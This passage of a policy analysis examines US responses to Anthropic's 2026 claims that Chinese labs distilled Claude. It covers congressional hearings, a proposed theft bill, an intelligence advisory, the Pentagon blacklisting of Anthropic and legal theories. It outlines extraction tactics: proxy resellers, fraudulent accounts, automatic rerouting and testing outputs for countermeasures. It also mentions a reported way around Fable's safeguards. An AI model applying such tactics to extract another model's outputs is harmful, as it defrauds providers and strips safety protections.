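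The analysis does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke US law. The chips could have been in Inner Mongolia, as the official said, or DeepSeek could have rented them in another country. *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China’s AI Workarounds* (Wright, 2026) reports that the US did not announce rules to stop China from using banned Nvidia chips remotely until November 2026. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials also worried that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries.

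The analysis also does not show whether V4 learned anything from Claude. If anything, it complicates Anthropic's explanation of Chinese progress, because a lab with a couple of thousand Blackwells needs less help from American models to keep up.

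## The letters to Congress and the response of the US government

### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's letters

OpenAI complained to Congress eleven days before Anthropic made its accusation public. On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition between the United States and China and recommends laws for other committees to take up. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically query American models and collect the answers for distillation. The committee later quoted OpenAI as saying that most such activity on its platform appeared to come from China, and occasionally from Russia.

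The committee had heard similar claims before. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It told the committee that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models, and that April the committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents the new memo as a sign that DeepSeek continued copying over the following year. But the memo, like the earlier statement, is OpenAI's own account, so it did not give the committee independent confirmation.

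Anthropic does not appear to have published a February letter to the House, and it may not have sent one. On 23 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that OpenAI had taken its complaint "further" than Anthropic by sending a memo to the committee. When the committee wrote about both companies in April, it cited OpenAI's memo but only a public post from Anthropic. Toner (2026), who testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee that month, cited the same two documents.

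However, ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that executives from both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation from China. The same article credits that committee with a report that the Select Committee published, so it may name the wrong committee here too. Anthropic had also shared its findings with US government bodies, and some lawmakers may have received them privately. If Anthropic did send a letter, no public source shows who received it, what Anthropic asked for or whether the letter added anything to the post.

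In a 10 June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls and sanctions, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 accounts. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, compared with about 690 in the February accusation. The letter concerns a different company, so its figures don't add to the case against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

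### The House hearing and report of 16 April

By April, leading members of the House Select Committee on China were treating the companies' accounts as established. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened a hearing on 16 April by saying that "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google have all verified that this is happening", according to the committee. But each company had reported on its own service, and Google had not blamed any particular Chinese lab. The committee's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, also pressed witnesses on the implications of distillation, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2026).

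The House Select Committee on China published a report on the same day, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). It deals mostly with chips and the machines that make them, and distillation is the seventh of its eight findings. The committee repeated the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the distillation campaigns.

The committee's staff did their own research on the resale market, examining the public websites of Chinese proxy services and the free software many of them run on. Developers had copied or modified two such programs, One API and New API, about 11,000 times. A service called CloseAI advertised "model distillation training" as a use, and its pricing page listed the cost of banned accounts as a business expense, next to bandwidth and payment fees. CloseAI named Alibaba, Tencent and two leading universities among its customers. Another service, Chatfire, supplied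 more than 70 smaller resellers and said it handled over $1 million of API use a day.

This evidence from outside the companies supports Anthropic's description of a large trade in access to banned models, but it doesn't connect that trade to the three labs. The customers the committee named don't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and the business figures come from the resellers' own advertising. The committee also said it had not confirmed whether the American companies knew about each service or had traced abuse to it.

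The committee went further than its evidence in places. It noted that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and concluded that companies answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt and answer. Web services normally encrypt such traffic, so a network operator can usually see that a customer is connected but can't read the messages. But the reseller can read them, and Chinese law could compel it to hand them over. The committee also called the labs' conduct "state-adjacent, and strategically directed", although Anthropic had said in February that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the government.

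The committee made several recommendations on distillation:

- The State Department should assess the threat and refer suitable cases to prosecutors.
- The Commerce Department should consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and should normally refuse those licences.
- Congress should define unauthorised distillation as a kind of controlled technology transfer.
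- Congress should fund a centre where AI companies and the government could exchange information about threats.

The proposed definition is very broad, covering anyone who evades access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms of service that forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor. A US start-up that paid for Claude under its own name and trained a small rival chatbot on 5,000 of the answers would be covered for breaking the terms of service, even though it had deceived nobody.

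### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Moolenaar had already introduced a narrower bill on 15 April, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the technical features of closed-source American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

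Most of the bill is about investigation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would have 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would also have to examine their methods, any help from foreign governments and the role of distillation in each lab's work. It would report to Congress 30 days later, update the report yearly for three years and publish a list of those responsible.

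The bill would use two existing powers to punish these organisations. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. The president could also freeze its property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. Because the bill says he "may" do this, he could hold back if a lab stopped its campaign, or use the threat in negotiations. Just Security sees this flexibility as a strength, though it acknowledges that American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have often disappointed.

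The investigation could fill a large gap in the evidence. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the debate has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models the labs targeted, and that the public record doesn't show how much any lab depends on distillation. Investigators with access to intelligence and several companies' records could compare them, but the bill doesn't guarantee that outsiders could check the findings. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported concerns that the government could put a lab on the public list because an AI company had accused it, without independent proof. One suggested remedy is to publish a summary of the evidence for each lab on the list.

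Critics also object that the bill relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can rewrite whenever it likes. A change by Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore alter whom the government may punish. 何 describes a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Anthropic's February allegations would easily meet that test, while the start-up in Ohio would not. The critics also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

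Sanctions would also affect American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to a listed lab, and firms that built products on the lab's open-weight models might not know whether they could continue. The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

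The bill has not become law. Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill, but on 15 November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for its passage. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### The White House memo and the State Department cable

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on 23 April, the day after the Foreign Affairs Committee's vote. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026).

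Kratsios said the government had information showing this, but he didn't publish it. His figure for the number of accounts could have come from Anthropic's 24,000, from intelligence or from several companies' reports combined. The White House didn't answer when ASIS International asked for more details. The memo shows that the administration accepted the general charge, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to test it.

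Anthropic had said that distilled models were unlikely to keep Claude's protections. Kratsios went further, writing that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip" them. He was more cautious about what the labs gained, writing that their products appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks".

In the memo, the government promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* doubted that this plan would frighten the Chinese labs. Moolenaar welcomed the plan in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026) and said he would keep working on legislation to restrict China's access to technology through distillation.

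Coordination between the companies is difficult because competitors that exchange information can break antitrust law. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about those rules was limiting what AI companies told each other about distillation. If Anthropic found 500 accounts that shared a payment card and wanted to warn OpenAI, courts would probably allow it, according to an article in Just Security, but a cautious company lawyer might still say no. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission removed a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information by stating that it was lawful if properly designed. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff member wrote the Just Security article, has asked the two agencies to issue a similar statement about distillation.

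On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats in a cable to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused. The choice of names suggests that officials were relying on Anthropic's account, or at least agreed with it, but the reported contents of the cable include no separate evidence.

### The charge that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5

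On 22 July Kratsios accused one company, Moonshot, of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 and using the results in Kimi K3, which it had announced six days earlier. He also said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable 5, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made the alleged distillation possible.

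Fable 5 had been available for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have collected nearly 9 million exchanges in that time at its average rate that summer, by Anthropic's count. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and pretraining a model of that size would probably take months, so answers from Fable 5 could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

Anthropic's September report offers little support for the part of the charge about Fable 5. The customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus, and the only distillation case it describes involving Fable is Zhipu's abandoned attempt. If Moonshot had succeeded in distilling Fable, Anthropic would have had good reason to mention it.

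Kratsios could still be right. Some of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges may have been with Fable 5 without Anthropic saying so, or the government may have had information from inside Moonshot or from a cloud provider. He may also have named Anthropic's best-known model when the evidence concerned Claude in general. Opus is a more likely source for most of what K3 learned from Claude, because Moonshot had had much longer to collect Opus's answers. Desai and colleagues found that K3's writing style resembles Claude's, which supports the weaker charge that K3 learned from Claude but doesn't show which Claude model Moonshot used.

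The charge about chips has better independent support. Unemployment Labs linked K3 to Blackwell chips in November, though its method can't show whether the chips were in Thailand.

### The advisory of 8 September

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a public advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu (which they called Z.AI) of distilling American models. Such an advisory warns companies about a threat and recommends defences, but it doesn't impose penalties or require the agencies to prove their case in court.

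This document has the strongest claim to independence of the official documents, because the agencies can intercept communications and obtain records that no AI company has. The agencies also covered models from four American developers, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Their list differs from Anthropic's in that it includes StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused in February, and leaves out Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused in September.

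The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe some tactics that go beyond those in Anthropic's February post. They say that labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and that the labs' software switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. They also say that labs tested the quality of the answers they collected to detect countermeasures. A lab might do this to check whether the American company had begun deliberately giving it poor training material. The lab could run such tests on its own computers, where Anthropic and OpenAI could not see them, so this detail may have come from intelligence or from someone at a lab.

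That inference is uncertain because the agencies don't explain in their summary how they know any of this. They give only a combined total for the six companies, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is compatible with Anthropic's counts but too vague to confirm them.

The agencies also repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5 for K3, which shows that the government still stood by Kratsios's charge seven weeks later. This counts as a second confirmation only if the agencies reached that conclusion separately. They also listed GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which are much older than GPT-5, and this is a reason to be careful with their account of which models were used to train which.

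### Sanctions and the October bill

The advisory raised expectations that the government would punish the labs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put none of them on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. Hansen was still asking for Entity List sanctions a month later.

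Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would do little to stop distillation directly. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, but according to Anthropic, it was still distilling Claude on a large scale in the summer of 2026. A listing mainly restricts what American suppliers may send to a company. Anthropic had already refused to serve Zhipu, and a company can open accounts under false names without a licence.

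A listing with a presumption of denial would still end any chance for DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax to get a licence to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which they need for training. That could deter a lab from distilling if it expects to buy H200s, but not if it already gets its chips through smugglers or rents them abroad.

Sanctions against the operators of fraudulent accounts would also miss labs that buy transcripts from data vendors. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

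A second, bipartisan bill focuses on defence. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on 22 October that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards, develop guidance against distillation. One of its sponsors said it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Common guidance could help smaller developers that lack Anthropic's detection staff. But stricter checks against misuse would still make a model harder for everyone to use, a trade-off Toner described to senators in April.

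### The House chairmen's report of 20 November

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, had opened a joint investigation on 29 April. The committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists concern about unauthorised distillation as one reason. But the chairmen mainly wanted to know why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and they began by writing to companies such as Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

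They published the results on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation covered how developers had trained the models and whether they had distilled other models. The chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", which is close to Anthropic's claim in February. This finding takes up only about two pages of the nearly fifty-page report.

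The investigators had documents and internal evaluations from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. These records are independent of Anthropic and can show why a business chose a Chinese model, how well the model performed and what it cost. They are much less likely to show how a lab in Beijing obtained its training data, because the American customer would have received only the finished model.

The House Homeland Security Committee lists the September advisory and consultations with leading AI developers among its sources on distillation. The chairmen wrote that "federal investigations" had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If they meant the advisory, the House report presents as government findings conclusions that may rest partly on what Anthropic and OpenAI told the agencies. The companies' claims, the advisory and the report may therefore share some of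 the same evidence and not be three independent confirmations.

The chairmen also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A lab that can buy good examples from an American vendor depends less on extracting them from Claude. Congress could also regulate these American firms without having to identify the customer behind a proxy account.

The investigators received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. The chairmen may therefore have seen evidence for the accusation that did not come from the companies, but they have made none public.

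## The dispute with the Pentagon in the same week

When Anthropic accused the three labs, it was also in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over how the military could use Claude. Four days after the accusation, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

### What the department demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history and treats most of the events as undisputed.

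In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted an offer to work together on improving reliability. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and better models could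 remove his objection to them, but those models would also make surveillance more effective.

The department objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If so, officials had some reason to worry about delays in a crisis. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

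Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing that policy, because it couldn't see the department's prompts or shut down a model that the department was running. The Chinese labs' requests, by contrast, passed through Anthropic's own service, where it could examine the traffic and ban accounts.

### From the January memo to the blacklisting

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. That month, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news outlets began reporting on the negotiations. The two sides kept exchanging draft contract language in private.

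They also disagreed about a past operation. Administration officials told Fox News that Anthropic had asked about Claude's reported role in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that they took the question as a sign of disapproval. Lin's order describes a similar complaint, about a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier, but doesn't name the operation. Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection.

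Amodei met Hegseth on Tuesday 24 February, the day after Anthropic published its accusation. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the department's terms. AP's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company’s AI* (2026) reported the deadline the same day. Lin puts the deadline at 5:00 p.m., while ARY News' *US Defense Dept gives Anthropic Friday deadline to drop AI curbs* gives 5:01.

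Hegseth threatened that the department might label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the government or anyone affiliated with the department. He said it might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to meet national security needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

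At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted his order to federal agencies, giving some, such as the Pentagon, up to six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law applied only to work done under the department's contracts, and promised to sue.

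Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, and its scope was much narrower than that of Hegseth's post. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about a revised contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic later told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

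The dispute is still in the courts because the department relied on two laws and Anthropic challenged each separately. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation under one of them as illegal retaliation for criticism, and the government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under the other law (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse thinks it probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

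### Whether Anthropic timed the accusation

The accusation came out a day before the meeting, so Anthropic may have wanted to show its value to national security while the Pentagon was questioning it. Fox News, which had the story first, covered both subjects in one article but reported no allegation that they were connected. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave Fox a different reason for naming the labs, suggesting that it could prompt "thoughtful government action", or at least engagement with the companies.

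Anthropic could have chosen the date with the meeting in mind. The dispute had been in the news since January, and Fox's article mentioned the planned meeting. But Anthropic was not responding to Hegseth's deadline, which he set the next day.

Some details fit the suspicion. Anthropic spoke to an outlet popular with the administration's supporters, and it warned that foreign governments could use distilled models in military and intelligence systems. But it would have had reason to do both even without the Pentagon dispute, because the same administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

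Other details fit less well with the idea that Anthropic published the accusation to help its case against the Pentagon. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei listed what Anthropic had done to protect America's lead in AI. He said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, stopped cyberattacks sponsored by the party, and argued for chip controls. He didn't mention the distillation campaigns, which would have belonged on that list. Anthropic's statements of 27 February and 5 March didn't mention them either.

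The accusation also reflected both well and badly on Anthropic as a defence supplier. It suggested that Claude was worth copying, but also that companies Anthropic had banned had used it through 24,000 accounts.

Several other things could explain the date. OpenAI had sent its memo to Congress eleven days earlier, on the day Google published its own report, so lawmakers were already paying attention to distillation. The future of chip exports to China was also unsettled, and Anthropic used the accusation to argue for keeping the export controls.

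Anthropic may instead have published that week because it had just finished its investigation. It has not said how long the investigation took, and Klein's "weeks to months" refers to the campaigns. Anthropic says it followed MiniMax's campaign through to the launch of a new model, the last event it described. If that model was M2.5, released on 13 February, Anthropic published only ten days later. If it was M2.1, released in December, Anthropic had about two months to choose when to publish.

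Other events in the two stories also coincided that winter. The new chip rule took effect on 15 January, the day Amodei emailed the department a detailed defence of his restrictions. OpenAI's memo and Google's report came out on 12 February, the day Amodei discussed the restrictions with the New York Times. There is no reason to think anyone planned either overlap.

A rough calculation shows how much weight the date can bear. January and February 2026 had 42 weekdays, five of them in the week of the ultimatum. If Anthropic had picked a weekday at random, it would have had a 5 in 42 chance, or about 12%, of landing in that week. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of Anthropic timing its accusation to the dispute, and that deliberate timing would certainly have meant that week. The date should then raise the estimate to

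0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 0.30

Even on assumptions that favour the suspicion, an innocent explanation remains more likely. If OpenAI's memo and the release of M2.5 had already raised the chance of publication that week from 12% to 25%, the estimate would rise from 5% to only about 17%. The 5% starting point is arbitrary, and a higher one would give a higher result.

Evidence of Anthropic's motive would have to come from inside the company. A message showing that Anthropic moved the publication date after learning of the meeting, or an account from someone who helped choose the date, would be strong evidence. Even if Anthropic timed the accusation around the meeting, the accusation could still be accurate.

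### A defender of American security and a supply chain risk

Hegseth's designation put Anthropic in a category meant for enemies. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system or maliciously add unwanted functions to it. The department's 2012 guidance refers to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. Amodei said Anthropic had itself cut off firms, some of which the department had officially listed as Chinese military companies.

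Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential, and Lin made the same point. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, such as the only maker of an engine part who might stop delivering it. But the supply chain law is about sabotage, which doesn't include refusing to sell a product on the buyer's terms.

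The department tried to show a danger of sabotage in a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It argued instead that Anthropic could not be trusted, because it might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

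Anthropic's work against distillation slightly supports that argument. In the February accusation, the company said it would make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models, and in June it disclosed that hidden measures limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. An official could reasonably ask what else a supplier might change without telling the user. But these measures were in commercial products, and Anthropic announced them itself. The department and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it.

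The two courts disagreed about how far to defer to the department on such risks. Lin found the department's case baseless. On the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Some of Anthropic's defenders cited competition with China in their criticism of Hegseth. On 25 February the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said that misusing the Defense Production Act would weaken the United States against China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

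The government also kept working with the company it had blacklisted. In April, White House officials discussed Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by Lin. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense. On 8 September, it and two other agencies accused Chinese labs of distilling Claude and other American models. The appeals court upheld the department's blacklisting of Anthropic 17 days later.

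This makes it less likely that officials backed the distillation charge as a favour to Anthropic, though they may still have relied on its data. The charge also suited the administration's policy towards China.

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic itself, restricting Mythos and Fable under powers meant to keep technology from foreign militaries and spy agencies. This essentially forced both models offline, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. Officials gave no public explanation. Anthropic thought a warning from Amazon had prompted the restrictions. Amazon's researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Four House members from both parties asked the department what risk it had seen and whether other companies should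 expect the same treatment.

The White House later claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for Kimi K3. The restrictions limit when that could have happened, because Moonshot could not have collected answers from Fable while the model was offline.

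## The law and the charge of hypocrisy

Anthropic called the three labs' conduct "illicit", but in February it accused them of breaking only its own terms of service and regional restrictions. No US law deals specifically with distillation, though Congress is considering a bill. For now a court would have to apply older rules on contracts, fraud, computer access, trade secrets and copyright.

Variant's *License to Distill* concludes that Anthropic has strong claims over deceptive access to Claude but weak ones over training another model on its answers. Variant is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the power of the biggest labs, so it has an interest in the claims over training being weak. But Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) takes much the same view, and argues that policy should target fraudulent access instead of treating distillation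 as theft.

### Contract

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid reselling Claude without approval, or helping anyone else do these things. The consumer terms for its chat service contain similar bans. To win a claim for breach, Anthropic would have to show that a lab had agreed to the terms, broken them and caused Anthropic a loss.

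Anthropic may have difficulty showing that a lab agreed to its terms. Customers accept them by clicking a button when they sign up, and American courts routinely enforce such agreements. But if a proxy service opened the account, the proxy service accepted the terms. A contract binds only the parties to it, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that the terms do not bind third parties who merely obtain the answers. Anthropic would have a good claim against the proxy service, but to hold Moonshot liable, for example, it would have to show that Moonshot had acted through the service or together with it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* warns that layered accounts and foreign intermediaries make this link hard to establish. A lab that only bought transcripts from a data vendor might have no contract with Anthropic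 at all.

Anthropic's terms would also limit what it could recover. They exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At Opus 5.5's later list prices of $4 to $20 per million tokens, the 16.55 million exchanges would have cost between about $130,000 and $3.3 million in total if they averaged 2,000 to 10,000 tokens each. California law, which governs the contract for customers outside Europe, generally doesn't let people limit their liability for their own fraud, so Anthropic might recover more if it proved deception. It could also ask a court to order the distillation to stop.

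Another obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims about copying. In 2024 a federal judge used it to reject part of a claim by X, the social network, against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold X users' posts. X didn't own the posts but was trying to control who could copy them. Anthropic's position is similar, because its terms give customers whatever rights it has in Claude's answers but forbid them to train competing models on those answers. Most courts let contract claims go ahead, though, and a paid service gives Anthropic a better argument than a free public website would.

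Preemption is more likely to defeat the ban on training than the rules about access, such as the one against unauthorised resale. Even for a breach of the access rules, Anthropic would need to show a loss caused by the access itself. In the Bright Data case, the judge accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim because X had not properly alleged such a loss.

If Anthropic won, it would still have to collect from a company in China. Its terms send most disputes outside Europe to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. That could help, because China has joined an international treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, so its courts are more likely to enforce an award than an American court judgment. But a Chinese court can refuse on public policy grounds, and a lab that never agreed to the terms hasn't agreed to arbitration. Variant says Anthropic has a legal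 right but no way to enforce it.

### False identities and stolen payment details

In a fraud case, Anthropic would have to prove that someone knowingly gave it false information, that it relied on that information, and that it suffered a loss as a result. A proxy operator who invents a university researcher to get into an academic programme would fit this description well. So would one who pays with a stolen card, since Anthropic or a bank may have to refund the cardholder.

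Fraud by a lab is harder to prove. Anthropic attributed the false identities and stolen cards to the proxy services, and it did not say that any of the three labs had used a stolen card. A court would want evidence that a lab's staff had ordered the deception or knowingly taken part, such as messages asking an operator for accounts in invented names. If the account holders paid the normal price, Anthropic would also have to explain what it had lost, since it had been paid for the service.

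Prosecutors could bring criminal charges without waiting for Anthropic to sue. They would still need the defendants to appear in court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who was paid to search a database had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to look up the records, even though he broke the rules on using the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms but probably does not break this law.

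Someone who returns after a ban is in a weaker position. According to Variant, courts have accepted that using fake accounts to return to a service after the owner has revoked permission can count as unauthorised access. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Their conduct resembles the proxy services' alleged use of stolen API keys.

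Anthropic would have to show whose access it had revoked. If it closed an account registered to an invented student, DeepSeek could say that Anthropic had never banned the company itself. A letter forbidding DeepSeek all further access would help answer that argument, but Anthropic has not published one. Its policy of refusing service to Chinese companies might also count, though a court could treat it as one more contractual rule.

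A private claim also requires at least $5,000 of loss. Some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion, in which case 50 hours of an investigator's time at $150 an hour would be enough. Other courts require harm to the computer system itself. Claude answering questions as designed may not count as that kind of harm, even if the answers were valuable to the person who asked.

### Trade secrets

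A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. To win a claim, the owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. Claude's parameters and Anthropic's training methods would probably qualify as trade secrets, but the labs saw only Claude's answers, which Anthropic gives to any customer who asks.

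The law also lets people work out how a product was made if they acquired it fairly. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) notes that this breaks trade secret law only when the method involves some other legal violation. The false accounts might count as one, because the federal statute includes misrepresentation among "improper means". Breaking the terms of service might be enough by itself. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that anyone who accepts a ban on distillation and knowingly breaks it loses the protection for reverse engineering. Tishler's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026) treats this as an open question.

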